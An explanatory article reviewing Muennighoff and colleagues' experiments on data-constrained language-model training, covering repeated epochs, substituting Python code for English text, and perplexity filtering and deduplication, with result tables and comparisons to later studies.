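# Code augmentation and data filtering in Muennighoff et al.'s "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models"

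## The data shortage and how the paper compared remedies

Data-constrained training means training a language model on less text than its size and computing budget call for. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) trained more than 400 models to find out what a developer should do in that position. They first presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, and the extended journal version of February 2025 has the full result tables. Most of the paper is about the simplest remedy, repeating the same text. A shorter part covers tests of two others, filling the gap with Python code and varying how strictly the text is filtered.

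A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model adjusts its parameters (the numbers that make it up) to predict each token in the training text from the ones before it. One full pass over the training data is an epoch. Researchers track progress by the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. In this kind of work they measure it on held-out text, which the model never saw in training. This matters when data is repeated, because a model trained on the same page forty times can predict that page from memory. Its training loss then keeps falling while its loss on held-out text gets worse.

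### Why text runs short

In 2022 researchers at DeepMind published a formula, now called the Chinchilla scaling law after one of their models, that relates loss L to the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the lowest loss any model could reach, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the second term is the loss added by too small a model and the third is the loss added by too little data. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a fixed compute budget allows a bigger model or more tokens but not both. Because the fitted exponents α and β are nearly equal, the best split increases both together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Training at this ratio is called compute-optimal, and it requires text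 to grow in proportion to model size. By this rule, the 530-billion-parameter model MT-NLG, which was trained on 270 billion tokens, needed 11 trillion, or more than 30 terabytes of text. Most languages have nothing close to that. A filtered web dataset for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian has about 100 million tokens.

English has much more, and forecasts of when it will run out have moved later. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) put the stock of high-quality language data at about 9 trillion words and expected developers to exhaust it before 2026, with median dates in 2024. That forecast prompted Muennighoff and colleagues' question, but it has since been replaced. In an update under the same title, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate an effective stock of around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They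 expect models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. The date is about 2028 if developers train compute-optimally, and 2027 if they "overtrain" fivefold, using more text and fewer parameters to make the model cheaper to run.

Two findings account for most of the revision. Carefully filtered web text turned out to match or beat curated sources such as books and papers, which raised the estimate about fivefold, and Muennighoff and colleagues' result on repetition raised it by a further factor of two to five. The 300 trillion tokens therefore already include the benefit of repeating data, and multiplying by it again would count it twice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, still gives the 2026–2032 range. It puts the training sets of leading models at tens of trillions of tokens, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the figure for several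 of their largest models, so outsiders can't tell how close the limit is.

### What a repeated token is worth

To measure the effect of repeating data, Muennighoff and colleagues fixed the model size and the total number of training tokens, and varied how many of those tokens were unique. The smaller datasets were subsets of the larger ones, so a run with less data could not benefit from data the others lacked. They reshuffled the data after every epoch. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes over 44 billion tokens finished with a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion tokens once.

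They then generalized from such runs with a formula for effective tokens, the number of fresh tokens that would give the same result as the repeated data:

D′ = U + U·R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions, which is epochs minus one. The constant R\* sets how fast repeats lose value; a fit to 182 training runs gave about 15.4. The formula comes from assuming that each pass teaches the model a fixed fraction δ less than the pass before. The passes then add up to a geometric series, U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U and so on. Writing R\* for (1 − δ)/δ and replacing the powers with an exponential gives the formula above. An R\* of 15.4 corresponds to a loss of about 6% per pass.

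If 21 billion unique tokens are seen four times, R = 3, e^(−3/15.4) is about 0.823, and 15.4 × (1 − 0.823) is about 2.73. The three repeats therefore count as 2.73 × 21, or about 57 billion fresh tokens. Adding the first pass gives about 78 billion, out of 84 billion processed. Heavier repetition is much less effective. By the same formula, 1.9 billion tokens seen 44 times count as only 29 billion. However long training goes on, the total cannot exceed 16.4 times the unique data.

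The value of R\* is less certain than its reported precision implies. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted several versions of the law to the same runs. The version they chose also discounts parameters beyond what the unique data can support. Without that discount, the fit was only slightly worse and R\* fell to 2.9. When they fitted the geometric series directly, the fit was slightly better and each repeat lost about 1% of its value rather than 6%. Under these alternatives, the 21 billion tokens in the example would count as about 60 billion and 83 billion, respectively.

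A more basic problem is that D′ can never fall below U, so the formula cannot represent repetition that does harm. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this. They excluded from the fit most runs in which extra epochs or parameters hurt, reasoning that a sensible developer would stop before that point, and they note that the formula badly underestimates the loss of models trained for 44 epochs. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports experiments in which too much repetition made loss rise instead of levelling off. Lovelace and colleagues count repeated tokens in full but add a separate penalty, which in its simplest form is proportional to R·N/U, so it grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its data. This fits better than the effective-token formula even on Muennighoff and colleagues' own published runs.

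The newest measurements also suggest that the formula overvalues repeated tokens. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each repeated run with measured one-epoch runs of the same model, without assuming a formula for the decay. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, roughly in line with the earlier paper. But at up to 20 tokens per parameter, the average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five epochs, while the formula with R\* = 15.4 puts that point at about 25. In a separate set of runs on one billion unique tokens, repeats over four epochs were worth 0.59 to 0.81 of fresh tokens, with larger models at the low end. At those rates, the 21 billion tokens above would count as 58 to 72 billion. Chai and Xiong's models were much smaller than 4.2 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over.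 The figures are also compatible with the 0.5% result. Where the loss curve is nearly flat, a tiny difference in loss corresponds to a large number of tokens, so training for up to four epochs can barely affect loss even if repeated tokens are worth noticeably less than fresh ones.

### One training length, several ways to fill it

To compare remedies, Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens each, the compute-optimal amount. They varied the data budget, the amount of unique natural-language text a run could use, cutting it in steps from 100% of the training tokens. They made up the difference with either repeated text or code. In the repetition runs, a 50% budget meant training on 42 billion tokens twice, and a 25% budget meant training on 21 billion four times. In the code runs, they replaced the missing text with Python files from The Stack,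 a large collection of source code, and shuffled the two kinds of data together. A smaller series used 2.8-billion-parameter models and 55 billion tokens.

The filtering runs started from about 178 billion tokens of raw text, more than the runs for any other remedy and roughly twice the training length, because noisy text is easier to gather than clean text. Muennighoff et al. filtered this pool and repeated what was left until it reached 84 billion tokens. The comparison therefore shows whether strict filtering followed by repetition helps someone with web text to spare, which is not quite the situation of someone who has run out.

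The text came from two web datasets, C4 and OSCAR. C4 is a cleaned English dataset whose creators deliberately removed anything that looked like code. OSCAR was cleaned less and contains more noise and duplication, along with some code. The presence of code in OSCAR shows up in the results even without added Python. On bAbI, a set of small reasoning puzzles that require keeping track of who is where, every C4 model without added code scored zero, while the 4.2-billion-parameter OSCAR models scored around 15 to 19 when trained for up to seven epochs.

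### Why the comparison uses a 19-task score

Held-out loss works for comparing repeated with fresh C4 text, because the test text comes from the same source as the training text, but it doesn't work for comparing models trained on different sources. A model trained on 90% Python has the lowest loss on Python and the highest on C4, and neither result shows whether code was a good substitute for English. Held-out loss also favors models trained on unfiltered data, because the held-out text is itself unfiltered and so resembles their training data more closely. Training loss has the opposite bias. A perplexity filter keeps only documents that another language model predicts well, so a model trained on them gets a low training loss almost automatically.

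The authors therefore scored every model on 19 natural-language tasks. Fourteen are question-answering or multiple-choice tests marked by accuracy, four ask the model to write a short text and measure its overlap with a reference, and the last is bAbI, which requires an exact match. Each model took each test six times, with zero to five solved examples in the prompt, which makes 114 scores per model. Raw scores from such different tests don't average sensibly, since guessing earns 50% on a two-choice question and nothing on a summary. Each score was therefore rescaled against chance:

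normalized score = 100 × (raw − chance) / (100 − chance)

A model with 55% accuracy on a two-choice task scores 10, and one with 45% scores −10. The paper averages the six scores for each task, then averages the 19 task results with equal weight. A 19-point change on a single task therefore moves the final figure by one point, however many questions the task has.

The reliability of a difference between two of these averages depends on how many times each model was trained. Muennighoff et al. trained each 2.8- and 4.2-billion-parameter model in the repetition experiments five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance factors in training. They did the same for the 4.2-billion-parameter code mixes on C4. The 2.8-billion-parameter code mixes had one run each, although the caption of their table gives five. The filtered models also had one run each, but were compared with unfiltered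 baselines that had five. All the 8.7-billion-parameter models were single runs.

### How repetition scored

The averages for the repetition runs with five seeds are as follows.

| Epochs | 4.2B, C4 | 4.2B, OSCAR | 2.8B, C4 | 2.8B, OSCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.1 ± 1.7 | 21.2 ± 0.2 | 20.9 ± 0.4 | 19.4 ± 0.5 |
| 2 | 22.3 ± 0.9 | 21.1 ± 0.4 | 20.4 ± 0.3 | 18.5 ± 0.2 |
| 3 | 21.9 ± 1.2 | 20.4 ± 0.3 | 20.4 ± 0.2 | 18.4 ± 0.4 |
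| 4 | 22.8 ± 0.5 | 20.6 ± 0.5 | 20.6 ± 0.2 | 18.2 ± 0.4 |
| 5 | 22.5 ± 0.6 | 20.4 ± 0.5 | 19.9 ± 0.9 | 18.2 ± 0.4 |
| 7 | 21.6 ± 0.5 | 20.6 ± 0.2 | 19.7 ± 0.2 | 18.1 ± 0.4 |
| 14 | 20.6 ± 0.6 | 18.7 ± 0.5 | 19.2 ± 0.5 | 16.8 ± 0.5 |
| 44 | 15.2 ± 1.0 | 14.0 ± 0.6 | 14.1 ± 0.4 | 12.7 ± 0.7 |

The 4.2-billion-parameter C4 models are the standard of comparison for the other remedies. Their score stays roughly level from one epoch (22.1) through two (22.3) to four (22.8), then falls to 20.6 at 14 epochs and 15.2 at 44. The small rise at four epochs is not good evidence that repetition helps, because more than half of it comes from CB, a test of whether one statement follows from another, which has only 56 questions. The one-epoch score is also the least reliable in its column. On the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, the one-epoch models vary by ±4.8 points and the two-epoch models by ±0.5,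 so at least one of the five one-epoch runs probably went badly. The same five runs are the no-code baseline for the Python experiments.

The OSCAR results are slightly less favorable to repetition. At 2.8 billion parameters, the average score drops by 1.2 points between one epoch and four, more than the listed spread, though the paper reports no significant difference up to four epochs. Most of that drop again comes from CB, along with the yes-or-no test BoolQ, and scores on both vary widely between seeds. It is also unclear how strictly to read the ± values, because the tables label them standard errors while the matching chart labels its band a standard deviation.

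Single runs are even noisier. The 8.7-billion-parameter C4 model scored 24.3 with three epochs and 26.8 with four epochs on a smaller dataset. The extra repetition is unlikely to explain this 2.5-point gain, since 1.7 points came from CB alone, where the score rose from −15.2 to 17.9.

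## Replacing part of the text with Python code

Code is an obvious candidate to fill the gap because it is plentiful and many language models already train on a little. PaLM and Gopher, two large models from Google and DeepMind, were trained on some code, but their developers published no test of whether it helped with English. Muennighoff and colleagues ran one, raising the share of Python from 0% to 90% in steps of ten percentage points. In the main series, 4.2-billion-parameter models trained on C4 and Python for a fixed number of tokens, so more Python meant less English. Models with 50% Python made one pass over 42 billion tokens of C4, and those with 90% made one pass over about 8 billion.

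| Python share | Average of 19 tasks | Average without bAbI | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22.1 ± 1.7 | 23.4 ± 1.8 | 0.0 |
| 10% | 23.7 ± 0.7 | 24.4 ± 0.7 | 12.5 ± 6.7 |
| 20% | 22.0 ± 3.0 | 22.5 ± 2.8 | 13.8 ± 7.2 |
| 30% | 23.1 ± 1.1 | 23.5 ± 0.8 | 15.8 ± 8.2 |
| 40% | 23.5 ± 1.0 | 23.9 ± 0.9 | 17.4 ± 9.2 |
| 50% | 23.8 ± 0.5 | 23.8 ± 0.5 | 23.2 ± 1.2 |
| 60% | 22.8 ± 1.0 | 22.8 ± 1.0 | 23.4 ± 2.0 |
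| 70% | 22.0 ± 0.6 | 21.8 ± 0.6 | 24.3 ± 1.4 |
| 80% | 20.8 ± 0.5 | 20.6 ± 0.6 | 23.2 ± 1.0 |
| 90% | 19.3 ± 0.3 | 19.1 ± 0.4 | 24.6 ± 1.8 |

Models trained with half of their English text replaced by Python averaged 23.8, no worse than the 22.1 of models trained on English alone. Above 50% Python, the average fell by about a point for each additional 10%. It was still level with the baseline at 70% Python (22.0) but dropped to 19.3 at 90%. The dip at 20% has a spread of ±3.0 and probably reflects one or two bad runs.

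### How parity becomes "2×" and "8×"

The "2×" claim comes from the 50% row. A mix with 42 billion tokens of English did about as well as 84 billion tokens of English, so Muennighoff and colleagues conclude that adding code doubles the effective tokens, even for someone who only cares about English. They use "effective tokens" more loosely here than in their work on repetition, to mean only that two benchmark averages were about equal.

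Muennighoff et al. also suggest combining the two methods: doubling the data with code and training on the result for four epochs. This gives eight times as many training tokens, which they expect to be as good as eight times as much unique data. An 84-billion-token run would then use 10.5 billion tokens of English and 10.5 billion of Python, each seen four times, but they don't report such a run. Their own formula values four epochs at about 3.7 times the unique data, which would make the total about 7.5 times, and even that assumes that repeating mixed data works as well as repeating pure C4. There would also be little room for code to show a benefit in this setting, because models that saw 12 billion tokens of C4 seven times, with no Python, already averaged 21.6.

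### What keeps the average up

Much of the apparent gain comes from bAbI, the set of puzzles about who is where. The score rises from 0 with no code to 12.5 at 10% code and 23.2 at 50%. That rise accounts for 1.2 of the 1.7 points by which the 50% models beat the baseline.

At this model size, the models trained with no code and with half code still score about the same when bAbI is excluded, at 23.4 and 23.8. But the 23.4 comes from the unreliable one-epoch runs. The 10% models are a steadier reference, and the 50% models score 0.6 points below them. The 10% and 50% models also have nearly the same 19-task average, so a small amount of Python brings almost all of the benefit.

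The 2.8-billion-parameter models do worse. As the Python share goes from zero to 50%, their average without bAbI falls from 22.0 to 20.1 on C4 and from 19.6 to 17.9 on OSCAR. With bAbI included, the average still falls, from 20.9 to 19.9 on C4 and from 19.4 to 17.8 on OSCAR. The bAbI score barely changes on OSCAR because OSCAR already contains code.

Each of these code mixes was run only once, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. BoolQ, whose scores are noisy, accounts for 0.8 of the 1.9 points lost on C4. But HellaSwag scores are much more stable, and they fell from 24.7 to 20.9 on C4 and from 16.3 to 13.7 on OSCAR, while the no-code runs varied by 0.3 points or less. These drops are hard to reconcile with Muennighoff and colleagues' statement that up to 50% Python maintains performance on all the natural-language tasks.

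### Code against a second pass over the same text

A developer with 42 billion tokens of English could train on them twice instead of adding Python code. The 4.2-billion-parameter runs allow a direct comparison of the two options, with the same amount of English data, the same training length and five seeds for each.

| Task | 42B C4 + 42B Python | 42B C4, two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 26.3 ± 0.6 | 30.2 ± 0.5 |
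| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 14.2 ± 1.0 | 17.8 ± 1.4 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 50.1 ± 4.5 | 57.7 ± 3.5 |
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 60.0 ± 0.7 | 62.6 ± 0.2 |
| PiQA (everyday physics) | 48.4 ± 1.0 | 50.8 ± 0.5 |
| CB (entailment) | 22.1 ± 4.8 | 8.5 ± 9.2 |
| E2E NLG (text from attribute lists) | 23.9 ± 0.6 | 18.8 ± 0.8 |
| WebNLG (text from database facts) | 10.4 ± 0.6 | 5.7 ± 0.2 |
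| bAbI | 23.2 ± 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 19 | 23.8 ± 0.5 | 22.3 ± 0.9 |

Python code gives a higher average score than repeated English and is better for bAbI and for turning structured data into sentences, but repeated English is better for judging what is plausible in everyday situations. Without bAbI and the noisy CB, repeated English has the higher average, at 24.4 to 23.9. At 2.8 billion parameters, its average is higher even with both tasks included, at 20.4 to 19.9 on C4 and 18.5 to 17.8 on OSCAR.

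Neither comparison shows how much the Python itself contributed. Measuring that would have required a model trained on only 42 billion tokens of C4. If that model had also scored about 22, the second half of training would hardly have mattered for these tasks, and the Python might have contributed nothing. If it had scored much lower, the difference would have come from the Python.

The paper's fitted formula for loss on C4 allows a rough estimate of how the missing control, a 4.2-billion-parameter model trained on only 42 billion tokens of English, would have scored. The formula predicts a loss of about 2.34 for that model, against 2.29 after 84 billion tokens. It predicts 2.35 for a 2.8-billion-parameter model after 55 billion tokens, and the models trained with that setup had an average score of 20.9. If similar loss means similar scores at both sizes, the control would have scored about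 21. The 50% code models scored well above that, so the Python probably did more than fill out the token count, although bAbI accounts for over a third of the lead. But the second 42 billion tokens of English would then add only about one point, less than the ±1.7 spread of the no-code baseline, so the experiment is too noisy to establish that code replaces English token for token.

### A test with matched text-only models

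Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) come closest to testing the 2× claim directly, in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* They trained models of 374 million parameters on C4 and code from GitHub, with five seeds per mix. In a "competitive" series, code replaced English within a total of 132 billion tokens, as in Muennighoff and colleagues' runs. In an "additive" series, they kept all 132 billion tokens of English and added up to 132 billion tokens of code. For each additive mix, they also trained a text-only model on the same total number of tokens. At a 50% code share, this compares doubling the data with code to doubling it with more English.

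They fine-tuned the models (trained them further on examples of a specific task) and tested whether they could handle new combinations of familiar words and structures. COGS and its simplified version COGS-vf require turning a sentence into a logical formula. English Passivization requires rewriting an active sentence as a passive one. The lines Petty and colleagues fitted to their results give these accuracies at 50% code:

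| Test | 132B English + 132B code | 264B English |
|---|---|---|
| COGS, familiar words in new roles | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| COGS-vf, familiar structures in new places | 24.5% | 14.6% |
| English Passivization | 64.4% | 81.7% |

Code matches extra English on the first test, beats it on the second and does much worse on the third. The values are approximate, especially for passivization, where the two fitted lines differ at 0% code even though the models there are identical.

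This table does not establish how many tokens of English one token of code can replace. On the second and third tests, the text-only lines slope down, so doubling the English did not improve accuracy. Code and English helped about equally only on the easy COGS cases, where the gain was between one and two points. These models had also trained on more than 350 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, so they were much less short of text.

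Petty and colleagues also used BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, leaving out those about code. They give no matched text-only results for these tasks, but the additive series is still informative because a smaller amount of English can't explain any harm it shows. On general-knowledge questions, their fitted line falls from 24% with no code to 19% when half the data is code. Five-digit arithmetic improves from 19% to 39%. Across the multiple-choice tasks in the competitive series, code significantly increased the variation in results and raised the upper quartile, but did not significantly change the mean.

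### 50%, 25% or less

Other researchers have recommended much smaller shares of code. Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained six 470-million-parameter models on 200 billion tokens each, with code shares of 0, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. They took the text from SlimPajama, a collection of web pages, books and papers, and removed its code. According to Petty and colleagues' summary, performance on natural-language tasks declines above 25% code.

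The 50% and 25% figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The 50% figure comes from Muennighoff and colleagues, who asked how much code a model can be trained on before it does worse than one trained with no code. The 25% figure marks the point where scores start to fall from their peak, which can happen well before they drop below the no-code level. In a separate experiment with 400 billion tokens, Aryabumi and colleagues found that a half-code model still beat a text-only one by 3.2% on natural-language reasoning.

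The order of the training data matters too, and a single percentage of code doesn't describe it. Their best model for reasoning trained first on 200 billion tokens of code and markup, then on 200 billion tokens that were 90% text. It trained on more code than text overall, yet it did better on reasoning than the model with an even mix throughout.

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) collected the design choices and benchmark scores of 92 open models, fitted a statistical model to predict the scores, and examined how the predictions changed with the share of code. More code was associated with better programming performance but lower scores on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and other language tests. Their often-quoted range of 15–25% is a compromise between programming and language performance. For language tasks alone, they put the best share at about 8%.

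The 92 models differ in many ways besides code, so Liu and colleagues checked the pattern by training their own 460-million-parameter models. The results largely agreed, but each model was trained on only 10 billion tokens, and Liu and colleagues measured loss because accuracy differences at that size were too small to trust. The 8% figure is close to the 10% share of code at which Muennighoff and colleagues' larger models had their best average score excluding bAbI.

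The choice of tasks explains another part of the disagreement. Code helps on bAbI and the two data-to-text tasks, which are three of Muennighoff and colleagues' 19 tests. Aryabumi and colleagues also tested factual recall with trivia questions, where replacing text is more likely to hurt. Results can differ even among tests that researchers group together. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models on nine data mixes and correlated the share of code with scores on "commonsense" benchmarks. For their one-billion-parameter models, the correlation was −0.94 on HellaSwag and −0.77 on PiQA, which concern everyday physical situations, but +0.51 on SIQA, which concerns social ones.

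The harm to physical reasoning is the better-supported half of that result. With only nine mixes, a correlation of 0.51 could easily be chance. The web share also fell as the code share rose, and no mix had less than 25% code, so the experiment can't show whether a little code is better than none. Still, the HellaSwag result agrees with the tables in Muennighoff et al.

The effect of model size is harder to assess. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments, training on 50% code did not hurt the performance of 4.2-billion-parameter models but did hurt that of 2.8-billion-parameter models, which might mean that larger models are less affected by having less English. But the baseline for the larger models was unreliable, and the code results for the smaller ones came from single runs. Aryabumi and colleagues repeated some of their comparisons at 2.8 billion parameters and found the same ordering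 as at 470 million, though they varied the share of code in steps only at the smaller size. None of these studies tested a full range of code shares above 4.2 billion parameters.

### Why code might help with language

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that models learn from code how to track a changing state over long texts. A program assigns a value to a variable and later changes it, much as a person in a bAbI story moves from the kitchen to the garden. The OSCAR results fit this idea, since those models solved some puzzles without added Python. Petty and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on code were better at tracking entities, though that study compared existing models rather than training matched ones.

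The bAbI scores are weaker evidence than they look. A model that named a random room would sometimes be right, so the C4 models that scored exactly zero probably failed to answer in the form the scoring requires. Some of the improvement may come from learning that form, which would also explain why a 10% share of Python is enough to produce half of the improvement.

Another explanation is that code accustoms models to formal structure. COGS, WebNLG and E2E NLG, where performance improved, all have structured input or output, while performance fell on passivization, where both are ordinary English. To check whether code had merely taught the models to write well-formed formulas, Petty and colleagues counted how often the brackets balanced, and code made almost no difference. The models had become better at assigning words to the right roles, though only when the output was a formula.

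The evidence conflicts on the broadest claim, that code improves reasoning in general. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reports that a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained partly on code beat text-only models of 2.6 and 13 billion parameters on most reasoning tasks. But Petty and colleagues point out that the model with code was trained on about 42 billion tokens, compared with about 26.5 billion for the others, so the extra data could explain the result. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) kept the total number of tokens fixed and found that pure code did not improve reasoning by itself and competed with knowledge-heavy tasks. It attributes part of the earlier gains to documents that mix code with explanations and mathematics. If that is right, a developer short of text would gain more from annotated notebooks and programming tutorials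 than from the plain Python files that Muennighoff and colleagues used.

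## Perplexity filtering and deduplication

Filtering shrinks a dataset, so a developer short of text has a reason to avoid it. If a filter keeps a quarter of the text, the model has to read that quarter four times as often to fill the same training run. Muennighoff and colleagues tested two common filters to see whether better text makes up for the extra repetition. They concluded that filtering helps mainly on noisy datasets, and advised developers with cleaner text to repeat it and add code instead.

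### How the filters work

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token before seeing it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p)

Muennighoff et al. scored every document in C4 and OSCAR by perplexity and kept the 25% with the lowest scores. A perplexity of 300 means that the model did as badly, on average, as if it were choosing among 300 equally likely tokens. They used a 5-gram model trained on the introductions of Wikipedia articles. It predicts each token from the previous four, using counts of short sequences in its training text. The filter therefore selects text that resembles an encyclopedia over stretches of five tokens, and doesn't measure whether a document is true or whether its paragraphs fit together. It left 80 billion tokens of OSCAR and 44 billion tokens of C4, so an 84-billion-token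 run on the filtered C4 data takes nearly two epochs.

Deduplication starts with a suffix array, an index of every position in the dataset, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position. Identical passages end up next to each other, so a program can find them by comparing neighbors instead of every pair of documents. Muennighoff and colleagues then dropped any document that shared a span of at least 100 characters, roughly a sentence, with any other document. As they describe it, the rule removes every copy, which is harsher than the method in *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web dataset that keeps one document from each group of near-copies. Deduplication left only 21 billion tokens of C4, enough for four epochs.

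OSCAR was too large to index in full, so Muennighoff et al. indexed a quarter of it and made two datasets. Deduplicating that quarter against itself left 9 billion tokens, which they used for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Removing everything in the full OSCAR that overlapped with the quarter left 94 billion tokens, which they used for the 4.2-billion-parameter model. The smaller model therefore made about six passes over its data during training, while the larger one made less than one full pass.

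Muennighoff et al. also tried filtering OSCAR with the filter from ROOTS, an earlier training dataset. The filter combines a perplexity filter with simple rules, such as discarding documents that are very short, repeat the same phrases or contain too few words like "of" and "and".

### Scores with and without filtering

| Filter | C4, 2.8B | C4, 4.2B | OSCAR, 2.8B | OSCAR, 4.2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
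| None | 20.9 ± 0.4 | 22.2 ± 1.4 | 19.4 ± 0.5 | 21.4 ± 0.5 |
| Perplexity, top 25% | 21.0 | 25.3 | 20.1 | 23.3 |
| Deduplication | 19.1 | 20.5 | 21.2 | 22.8 |
| ROOTS | – | – | 19.1 | 22.0 |

Deduplication hurt performance on clean C4 and improved it on noisy OSCAR, which fits the paper's summary that filtering mainly helps noisy datasets. The perplexity results don't fit that summary. The largest gain from any filter, 3.1 points, came from perplexity filtering on C4, where text can be clean but uninformative.

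Each filtered model is a single run, so small differences such as those for ROOTS are weak evidence. The 3.1-point gain is better supported, because two looser filters on C4 also helped at 4.2 billion parameters. Keeping the half of the data with the lowest perplexity gave a score of 24.7, and keeping the middle half gave 24.0. Each filter left 89 billion tokens, so neither model repeated any text. About a quarter of the 3.1 points comes from CB, a 56-question entailment test on which the unfiltered models varied by ±16.6. Without CB and BoolQ, the gain is 2.2 points. The reason the same filter had almost no effect on the smaller C4 model is much less clear.

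In all four comparisons, the filter also raised scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, by 2.8 to 7.7 points and lowered scores on PiQA, a test of everyday physics, by 0.6 to 4.5 points. One would expect this from a filter that selects text resembling Wikipedia.

The comparisons above mix the effects of filtering and repetition, but the repetition runs can be used to separate them roughly. Unfiltered C4 cut to 42 billion tokens and seen twice scored 22.3, so perplexity filtering still added about 3 points at equal repetition. Deduplication looks slightly worse than no filtering on C4, scoring 20.5 against 22.8 for unfiltered C4 cut to 21 billion tokens and seen four times. It looks better on OSCAR, where the smaller model scored 21.2 when trained on 9 billion deduplicated tokens and 18.1 when trained on 9 billion unfiltered tokens.

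### Two tasks behind the loss on C4

Nearly all of deduplication's loss on C4 comes from BoolQ and CB:

| Task | 2.8B, unfiltered | 2.8B, deduplicated | 4.2B, unfiltered | 4.2B, deduplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 18.8 ± 3.4 | 1.5 | 22.4 ± 3.3 | 2.2 |
| CB | 20.0 ± 4.7 | 0.4 | 9.3 ± 16.6 | 0.9 |
| Average of the other 17 | 21.0 | 21.3 | 23.0 | 22.7 |
| Average of all 19 | 20.9 | 19.1 | 22.2 | 20.5 |

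The two tasks account for slightly more than the whole drop in score at 2.8 billion parameters and about 1.5 of the 1.7 points lost at 4.2 billion. The drop on BoolQ is several times the spread between seeds and appears at both sizes, so it is probably real. But both tasks require one of two or three fixed answers, and a model biased toward one answer can score at chance even if its comprehension is no worse. The models trained on deduplicated data also did better on StoryCloze, COPA, PiQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande at both sizes, so it is too strong to conclude from these results that deduplication does not help.

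In the OSCAR results, by contrast, an outlier lowers the gain. The larger deduplicated model scored 2.4 on E2E NLG, where unfiltered models averaged 21.6. Leaving out that task raises the gain from 1.4 points to about 2.6.

Deduplication also has benefits that average task scores don't measure. *Merlin*, a 2026 paper on removing duplicate text from prompts, cites Lee and colleagues (2022) for the finding that removing exact repeated passages cut verbatim memorization about tenfold. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledge this kind of benefit, though training on the deduplicated text for four epochs probably reverses some of it. They also point to earlier work in which repeating just 0.1% of the training data 100 times did significant damage. Deduplication prevents this kind of uneven repetition, which can be more harmful than a few passes over all the data.

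### When copies are a sign of quality

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, give a reason why deduplication can lower scores. They used DCLM-baseline, a strictly filtered web dataset that still contains many duplicates because its makers deduplicated it in separate pieces. They sampled it in several ways, trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens of each sample, and scored the models on 22 tasks.

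A random sample scored 44.4. It contained few duplicates because it was much smaller than the full dataset, but pages with many copies were more likely to be in it. Removing duplicates first gave every page the same chance of being sampled and lowered the score to 41.7. Taking only pages with at least seven copies, and keeping one copy of each, raised it to 45.8, even though this discarded over 96% of the documents. Widely copied pages were evidently better than average. But keeping the copies was harmful, as a sample with as much duplication as the full dataset scored only 34.1.

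Muennighoff and colleagues' rule, which drops every document that shares a sentence with another, would remove these widely copied pages. That may have contributed to the poor result on C4, although nobody has tested it there. *FineWeb2* found that the benefit of deduplication varied greatly between languages. Its researchers removed the copies and then repeated some documents according to how many copies of each they had found, which helped even in languages where deduplication alone did little.

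Fang and colleagues suspected that deduplication matters more when a developer repeats the whole dataset many times, but their evidence is thin. After one epoch, 12-billion-parameter models scored 55.0 when trained on the original data and 53.3 when trained on the deduplicated data. After ten epochs, the scores were 49.0 and 49.5. On MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, the models trained on the original data scored higher at every number of epochs tested.

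*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that documents with the same meaning but different wording increasingly act as duplicates as models become more capable, because they change the model's parameters in the same way. A search for shared 100-character spans would miss these duplicates.

### Ten passes over the best tenth

Fang and colleagues also tested more directly whether strict filtering is worth the repetition it requires. They compared ten epochs of DCLM-baseline with one epoch of RefinedWeb, keeping the number of training tokens fixed. DCLM-baseline is roughly the top tenth of RefinedWeb, as ranked by a quality classifier. The filtered set gave better results at several compute budgets, provided that they increased weight decay, which pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training and makes memorization harder.

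For 12.6-billion-parameter models trained on 252 billion tokens, doubling weight decay raised the score after ten epochs from 0.489 to 0.523. A single epoch of equally well-filtered text scored 0.550, so repetition still lowered the score, but by less than using worse text did. Muennighoff and colleagues kept settings such as weight decay fixed, which may have made heavy repetition look more harmful than it has to be.

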